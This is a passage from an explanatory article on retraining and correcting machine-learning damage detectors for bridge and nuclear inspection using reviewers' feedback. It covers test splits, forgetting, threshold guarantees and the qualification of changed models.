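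Some disagreements can be settled with a close-up or a site visit, but disagreements about how to draw the outline require a written rule. Hannan, Doster and colleagues (2025) point out in *FMG-Det* that two people rarely draw exactly the same box, and that inaccurate boxes can severely harm a detector trained on few examples. In the Flemish photographs that Bartczak and colleagues used for training, some boxes contained only the steel while others included the surrounding spall, and some contained one bar while others contained a whole group.

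That project also shows why labels suggested by a model need checking. The team labelled about 500 photographs by hand, then used a preliminary model to help label the rest. The model often produced false labels, some only a few pixels across. The team examined the smallest boxes as separate cropped images and removed 453, then several inspectors reviewed the photographs in multiple rounds. Cropped boxes are quick to check, but a small real bar may be hard to recognize without its surroundings, so someone should look at the full photograph before deleting a doubtful box.

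Software can help decide which labels to check first. *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (2026) tested such a method on agricultural images with deliberately added errors. When errors were rare, the method typically found more than 90% of missing and unnecessary boxes, but it was less successful with misplaced ones. Real errors seem to be harder to find. Penquitt and colleagues report that methods that had worked well on artificial errors struggled with the real ones in their collections.

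At Los Alamos, Szklarzewski and colleagues used disagreement between models and labels to choose images for expert review. They trained 19 models to recognize normal metal parts, using only images that people had labelled as good, and then ran each model on its own training images. If at least six models flagged an image as abnormal, the team prioritized it for expert review but did not change its label automatically.

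The team also retrained the models without the flagged images and published the new average F1 scores of ten models on each of the three colour profiles.

| Colour profile | Models that improved | Models that got worse | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | +0.03 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | +0.13 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | −0.08 |

Of the 30 scores, 17 rose and 13 fell. One model, CFlow, improved from 0.17 to 0.53 on the second profile but dropped from 0.72 to 0.31 on the third. Each test had only 49 to 58 images, so a few different decisions could change a score considerably. The ten models were the ones that scored best on the first profile after the removal, which probably makes the average gain there look too large.

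Szklarzewski and colleagues recommend reviewing flagged images selectively instead of removing them all. They do not report how many images the models flagged or what the experts decided, so some of the removed images may have shown good parts that looked unusual. Without those examples, a model could become more likely to mistake an unusual good part for a defective one.

A bridge owner could run several other models on the rejected candidates and the photographs labelled undamaged, then send an expert the places that most of those models flag. If the expert finds a crack, the owner has recovered a missed finding. If the expert confirms that the concrete is sound, the photograph is a hard negative that automatic removal would have discarded.

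## Retraining the model and deciding whether to release it

Researchers have proposed retraining damage detectors on inspectors' corrections since at least 2018. Karaaslan, Bagci and Catbas (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Infrastructure Assessment Using Mixed Reality Systems*, proposed a headset that outlines cracks and spalls while an inspector examines a bridge. The inspector could redraw an outline or change the minimum score for showing a defect, and the system would save these changes for retraining. The researchers expected the system to become more accurate over time.

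Retraining can make a model worse, overall or for one type of damage. Reviewers may not notice, because they mostly look at what the model flags. The owner therefore needs a test that each new version must pass before it replaces the current one.

### One retraining cycle

1. Collect the labels that reviewers, auditors or site visits have settled, and leave out the doubtful ones.
2. Set aside all photographs of certain structures for testing, and have people label every piece of visible damage in them.
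3. Combine the new labels from the other structures with the old training data.
4. Train a new version of the model.
5. Run the current and new versions on the test structures, and compare them for each damage type and each structure.
6. Run both versions on the next few real inspections. Reviewers work from the current version's findings, and an expert later judges the places where the two versions disagree.
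7. Release the new version if it passes, and keep the old one in case the new one has to be withdrawn.

The comparison in step 5 has to cover each damage type separately, because a good total can hide a serious loss in one type. In this invented example, the test structures have 300 defects.

| Damage | Defects | Found by the current version | Found by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracks | 200 | 140 (70%) | 164 (82%) |
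| Spalls | 80 | 64 (80%) | 66 (83%) |
| Exposed reinforcement | 20 | 18 (90%) | 12 (60%) |
| All | 300 | 222 (74%) | 242 (81%) |

The new version misses eight of the 20 exposed bars, up from two, but an owner who saw only the bottom row would release it because overall recall rises by seven percentage points.

With so few exposed bars, the owner also has to consider whether a difference between the versions is due to chance. Suppose the new version misses six bars that the current one finds, and finds none that the current one misses. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and six tosses all come up the same way only about 3% of the time. Two misses instead of six would be much weaker evidence that the new version is worse, because two tosses come up the same way half the time.

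Step 6 can reveal problems that the test structures do not, such as errors caused by a new camera or wet concrete. The expert who judges the disagreements between the two versions should not know which version flagged a place. Judging only the disagreements takes much less time than a full search, but it can't reveal damage that both versions miss, so the owner still needs a random audit.

The owner should decide before release what would justify withdrawing the new version. One reason could be a serious defect that the old version flags and the new one misses. After a withdrawal, someone should run the old version on every photograph that reviewers checked with the new one, since signed reports may omit damage that the old version would have flagged.

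### Why the test needs whole structures

Many developers find it easier to pick test photographs at random, but drone photographs overlap, so the same defect can appear in both the test and the training data. Suppose each defect appears in six photographs, and a fifth of all photographs go into the test. For any test photograph of a defect, the chance that the other five are also in the test is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. The model would therefore have been trained on almost every defect in the test, and could score well by recognizing those particular defects.

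Keeping all the views of a defect together only partly solves the problem, because other photographs of the same bridge share its concrete, joints, stains and lighting.

Karim, Qin and colleagues (2020) show in *A semi-supervised self-training method to develop assistive intelligence* how much the choice of structure can matter. They trained a model to outline ten kinds of bridge parts, such as piers, joints and bearings, in drone video, but not to detect damage. They developed it for one bridge, then tried it on two others.

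| Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge they developed it for | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| A fairly similar bridge | 76.8% | 73.0% |
| A less similar bridge | 61.2% | 60.0% |

A test on the first bridge alone would have suggested that the model misses about one in 16 parts, but it missed two in five on the third bridge.

Testing a model on a separate structure can still give a misleading result if only one structure is used. Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) tested models on ultrasonic images for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*. A model trained on a steel plate with saw cuts found 262 of 270 flaw images from one pipe section, with no false alarms. On another pipe section, a model trained on the same plate found none of the 128 flaw images. Its accuracy was still 73%, because it correctly passed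 all 352 images without flaws.

The best split also depends on how the owner will use the model. An owner who inspects the same 40 bridges every two years can train the model on earlier inspections and test it on the latest one. That is a fair test for those bridges, but the score will probably overstate how well the model works on a bridge that wasn't in the training data.

Test structures also become less useful over time. If developers keep changing the training until the test score rises, they are fitting the model to those structures. Karim and colleagues stopped retraining once precision, recall and F1 had reached their targets on the test images, which probably made the final figures slightly too high. Owners should add new test structures regularly and move the old ones into the training data.

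### Ways of using the feedback

| Method | What it does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Trains a new version on all the old and new labels | It takes longer and requires access to the old data |
| Fine-tuning | Continues training the current version, often on new labels only | The model gets worse at what the new labels do not cover |
| Active learning | Chooses the images that are most worth labelling | It may never choose damage that the model confidently ignores |
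| Self-training | Uses the model's own findings as labels | The model's mistakes become training data |

Active learning and self-training are ways of getting labels, so an owner who uses them still has to choose between full retraining and fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on the current examples. If those examples all show cracks, nothing in the calculation prevents the adjustments from making the model worse at detecting exposed bars. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026) point out in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* that updating a deployed model's weights requires careful safeguards against it.

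The simplest safeguard is to include old examples of every damage type in each round of training. But an owner who bought the model may not have the supplier's original photographs. In that case, training only the last layers of the network limits how much the model can change, and the comparison by damage type can show whether it has become worse at detecting any type.

Karim and colleagues kept the old examples and combined active learning with self-training. They started with Mask R-CNN, an existing model, part of which had already been trained on more than 120,000 photographs of everyday objects. People labelled 40 images, and the model trained on them had a recall of 74.4%. An inspector labelled eight more, and recall rose to 90.3%. The model also trained for longer in that round, so the eight images may not explain the whole gain.

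The software then looked for parts that the model had probably missed. It picked out parts with a score between 0.5 and 0.9 if the model had confidently found the same kind of part nearby in two consecutive earlier frames. Over two rounds, this method supplied 70 more training images. The inspector labelled 18 of them, and the model labelled the other 52.

People labelled 66 images in total, which took 3.58 hours. For comparison, the team trained a model on 440 labelled images without the extra rounds. Labelling those took 23.8 hours, and the results were slightly worse, with a precision of 89.7% and a recall of 92.3%.

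Self-training worked poorly without the inspector. When the model supplied all the labels in the last two rounds, recall fell from 90.3% to 75.7% and then recovered only to 76.7%, although precision rose. Recall probably fell because parts the model missed were treated as background in the next round of training.

That comparison does not isolate the value of the inspector's labels, because the two methods also added different images. Self-training added the images on which the model was most confident, while the other method added images in which the model had probably missed damage. The exact number of images the inspector labelled in the last two rounds made little difference. The final F1 was 91.9% with 14 images, 92.7% with 18 and 93.0% with 26.

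The 66 images are a poor guide to how many images of damage an owner would need, because piers and barriers are large and easy for people to agree on, and fine cracks often are not.

### Correcting a detector without retraining it

In August 2026, Abbas and colleagues described a way to correct a detector in minutes, without a machine-learning team. It works with PatchCore, a detector that stores examples of normal appearance and flags anything that looks too different from them.

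PatchCore divides each image into 784 overlapping patches and describes each patch with 1,536 numbers. It keeps a small selection of patches from normal images in a *memory bank*. For a new image, it calculates each patch's average distance from the nine most similar patches in the bank. The image's score is the largest of these averages, so one very unusual patch is enough to flag the image.

The correction method has five steps:

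1. The software shows the reviewer an image that the detector got wrong.
2. The reviewer marks it as normal or defective.
3. If it was a false alarm, the software adds the image's patches to the bank, but only those that differ enough from what the bank already contains.
4. If it was a miss, the software finds the image's most unusual patch and deletes the five stored patches closest to it.
5. The software recalculates the threshold and all the scores, then shows the next error.

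Abbas and colleagues tested this on 15 categories of factory products and materials, such as metal nuts, toothbrushes and leather. They used 20 different splits for each category and measured AUROC on images kept out of the correction process. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of normal and defective images.

The method helped most when the detector started with only ten normal images. It significantly improved 12 of the 15 categories and harmed none. For metal nuts, the score rose from 0.677 to 0.927 after an average of 42 reviews, slightly above the 0.900 that an uncorrected detector scored when trained on the full data. When the detector started with the full data, four categories improved, ten did not change significantly and one, a metal grid, got worse.

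Without the filter in step 3, the detector got significantly worse at four categories on new images. Its scores on the reviewed images still went up, because the bank then contained patches from those images and the detector recognized them. A supervisor who watched only those scores would have thought the corrections were working.

Correcting misses did not help. On toothbrushes, correcting only false alarms gave the full improvement, while correcting only misses slightly lowered the score. A normal patch that resembles a defect also resembles other normal patches, so deleting it can make sound products look defective. When Abbas and colleagues chose which patches to delete more accurately in a small test, the score fell from 0.81 to about 0.55, close to random guessing. Storing examples of defects in a second bank also failed.

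On a bridge, the method might therefore teach a detector to ignore joints, lichen or spider webs, but an owner should not expect the method to find cracks the detector missed. A reviewer who marks a real crack as normal could also do lasting harm, because the bank stores patches of the crack and similar cracks then get lower scores. The risk is greatest for a new detector, because one image can add up to 784 patches to a bank that starts with only 78.

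The experiment used factory photographs, which are much more uniform than photographs of old concrete, and a simulated reviewer who was always right. Abbas and colleagues also found that the same labels would have been just as useful in the original training. The main benefit is speed, since the most successful corrections of fully trained detectors took 13 to 20 reviews, or about 13 to 20 minutes at one minute each.

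They also tested whether it matters which errors the reviewer corrects first. Choosing the images closest to the threshold, a common form of active learning, gave the same final results as choosing at random. In most categories, the reviewer eventually corrected nearly all the errors either way. Order could matter more to a bridge owner who can label only a small share of the photographs.

### Adjusting the threshold to limit misses

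An owner can also leave the model unchanged and use feedback to adjust its threshold. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) describes a way to do this with a mathematical guarantee. The paper uses "false positive" to mean an abnormal item that the system passes as normal, which in inspection is a miss, so the guarantee limits misses, not false alarms.

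At first, a person checks every item. Once the system has enough labels, it starts passing the items that look most normal. People still check all the flagged items and a random share of the rest (20% in the experiments). The system uses these labels to estimate the share of abnormal items it misses, then adds a margin for chance. It flags as few items as it can while keeping the estimate plus the margin below a limit such as 5%.

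Suppose people confirm 390 defects among the flagged items and find 2 more in a 20% sample of the unflagged items. Each of those 2 represents five defects, so the system has probably missed about 10 defects out of 400, or 2.5%. The margin for chance can then be at most another 2.5 percentage points.

The method saves no work until people have checked many examples of damage. In a simulation where 2.5% of items were abnormal, people had to check about 14,000 items before the system could pass any, compared with about 1,800 when 20% were abnormal. In both cases, that included roughly 350 abnormal items, more than five times the number of findings at Merendree.

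Even that is optimistic, because the simulation used a smaller margin than the mathematical proof does. With the proof's margin, the system would need more than 8,000 confirmed defects to guarantee a 5% limit, even if it considered only one threshold. Few bridge owners have that many for one model and one kind of photograph.

The guarantee also assumes that people label everything correctly and that damage keeps looking the same. If a new kind of damage appears, the estimate can be wrong for a while. Using only the most recent labels helps the system adapt faster but makes the margin for chance larger.

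A system can meet a limit on total misses while missing every defect of one type. If exposed bars make up 4% of all defects, for example, a system could miss all of them and still meet a 5% limit. An owner would therefore need a separate limit for each serious type of damage, and enough confirmed examples of each type to check it.

*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) extends the method by also retraining the part of the system that gives the scores. The new version replaces the old one only if it passes clearly more of the normal items without a check. With 1,000 normal test items and 95% confidence, it would have to pass about 9 percentage points more. This rule prevents most accidental downgrades, but it also rejects small improvements unless the test set is very large.

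Yamada and colleagues estimate the miss rate using only labels collected after the new version was trained, so that the guarantee still holds after retraining. A bridge owner should do the same when choosing a threshold for a retrained model, because its scores on its training photographs will look too good.

### How a damage type can disappear from the findings

Retraining on reviewed findings can gradually make a model worse at detecting a type of damage. If reviewers mistake some hairline cracks for stains and reject them, the next version gives hairline cracks lower scores, so fewer of them pass the threshold. Reviewers who look only at flagged places then see fewer of these cracks and add fewer labels that could correct the model. The unflagged cracks also end up in the training data as background, which lowers the scores further.

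The table uses a made-up example of a set of bridges, in which 100 photographs each show one hairline crack. Reviewers accept three-quarters of the cracks the model flags. About 9,000 other unflagged photographs show no damage.

| Model version | Flagged cracks | Accepted | Rejected | Unflagged cracks | Expected in a random 5% of unflagged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 45 | 15 | 40 | 2 |
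| 2 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 3 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 80 | 4 |

Reviewers accept 75% of the flagged cracks every time, so the acceptance rate gives no warning. The reports list 45 cracks, then 30, then 15, and the owner might conclude that the bridges are improving.

The random sample shows the opposite trend. Each crack in a 5% sample represents about 20, so the estimated number of unflagged cracks rises from 40 with the first version to 80 with the third. The probability that the sample contains none of them falls from 13% to 2%. Searching about 450 photographs would take just under 4 hours at 30 seconds each.

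Two to four cracks are too few to retrain a model on, but the owner can learn from them what to look for. Someone can then search more photographs for hairline cracks, correct the earlier rejections, and add the new cracks and the corrections to the training data. If the searcher also mistakes hairline cracks for stains, the same error will go back into the training data.

Active learning is a weaker remedy because it usually chooses images with scores near the threshold, while a random sample includes cracks regardless of their score. The software that Karim and colleagues used to find misses ignored any score below 0.5. It could recover a crack with a borderline score, but not one whose score had been lowered to 0.1 by earlier retraining.

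The test structures can also reveal the problem, since recall for hairline cracks would fall from one version to the next. This works only if the test labels include those cracks. Otherwise, a version that ignores them would appear to raise fewer false alarms.

### When a changed model needs fresh approval

Nuclear plants have more formal rules for changing an inspection method than most bridge owners do. Before a plant relies on a difficult or safety-critical method, independent experts may have to *qualify* it, which means assessing written evidence that it works and often running trials on test pieces with known defects. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) publishes guidance on qualification.

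ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) requires frozen software, meaning that the model has stopped learning, because its performance could otherwise change during or after qualification. ENIQ suggests that a second model could learn from new inspections in parallel. Inspectors could not use its results, but it could become the next version to be qualified. ASTM (2021), a US-based standards organization, also limits its guide on defect-recognition software to systems that stay fixed after qualification.

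A detector that changes after every reviewer decision would not meet these conditions. An owner could still use the method Abbas and colleagues describe by applying the corrections to a copy of the detector, testing it, and releasing it as a new version.

Under ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), certificates for equipment and procedures can remain valid indefinitely if nothing changes. An editorial change to a procedure may need no assessment, as long as a record links it to the certified version. Technical changes always go to the qualification body, which can extend the certificate if the evidence is good enough or ask for more checks.

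A retrained model or a new threshold would presumably count as a technical change, because either one affects which defects the inspector sees. A new camera or a greater flying distance could matter just as much, even if the model stays the same.

The amount of evidence should depend on the risk. ENIQ's options range from a short statement based on existing evidence to blind trials on full-size test pieces, where the people taking the test don't know where the defects are. A bridge owner could use a modest test for a model that supports an inspector who still searches everything, and a much stricter one for a model used to choose which concrete no one will inspect. But ENIQ concludes that even a model that only checks a person's finished analysis needs qualification, because its results could influence people.

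ENIQ also recommends keeping blind test pieces and information about their defects secure. Bridge owners can do the same by withholding the test photographs and their labels from the supplier. If the supplier needs to see them to understand a failure, the owner should test the next version on photographs of other structures.

ENIQ advises watching the false-alarm rate after release. When a model receives unfamiliar data, false alarms are likely to increase before anyone notices more misses, because there are far more undamaged places than damaged ones. An increase is a useful warning when the camera is new or the bridge is unusual. Watching the rate would not catch the loop that hides hairline cracks, because the model flags less each time it is retrained, so the owner also needs random samples.

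Work for the NRC shows why a new version of a model needs its own test. Elen and colleagues evaluated a commercial model for ultrasonic inspection on mock-ups of welds that join different metals. The version they received in April 2025 found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies a total of 40. Its precision was only 44%. A version received that summer found every flaw but raised more false alarms.

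The improvement in detection could be chance. If the two versions were equally good at detecting flaws, three differences would all favor the same version a quarter of the time. The increase in false alarms might also make analysts less careful, but no analysts used the results in this test. A plant would have to test analysts and the model together to find out whether the new version leads to fewer missed flaws.

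Elen and colleagues do not report what the vendor changed between the versions, so the comparison does not measure the effect of retraining on inspectors' decisions. Their data also came from mock-ups, not working plants. In *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*, Elen lists retraining the weld models as a next step, to assess whether individual sites have their own requirements.

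A bridge owner could measure the effect directly by saving both versions' findings during the side-by-side run in step 6 and having people search a random sample of photographs without seeing either version's boxes. If the new version differs only in its training on reviewers' decisions, the owner can estimate how much damage each version finds and how many false alarms each produces.
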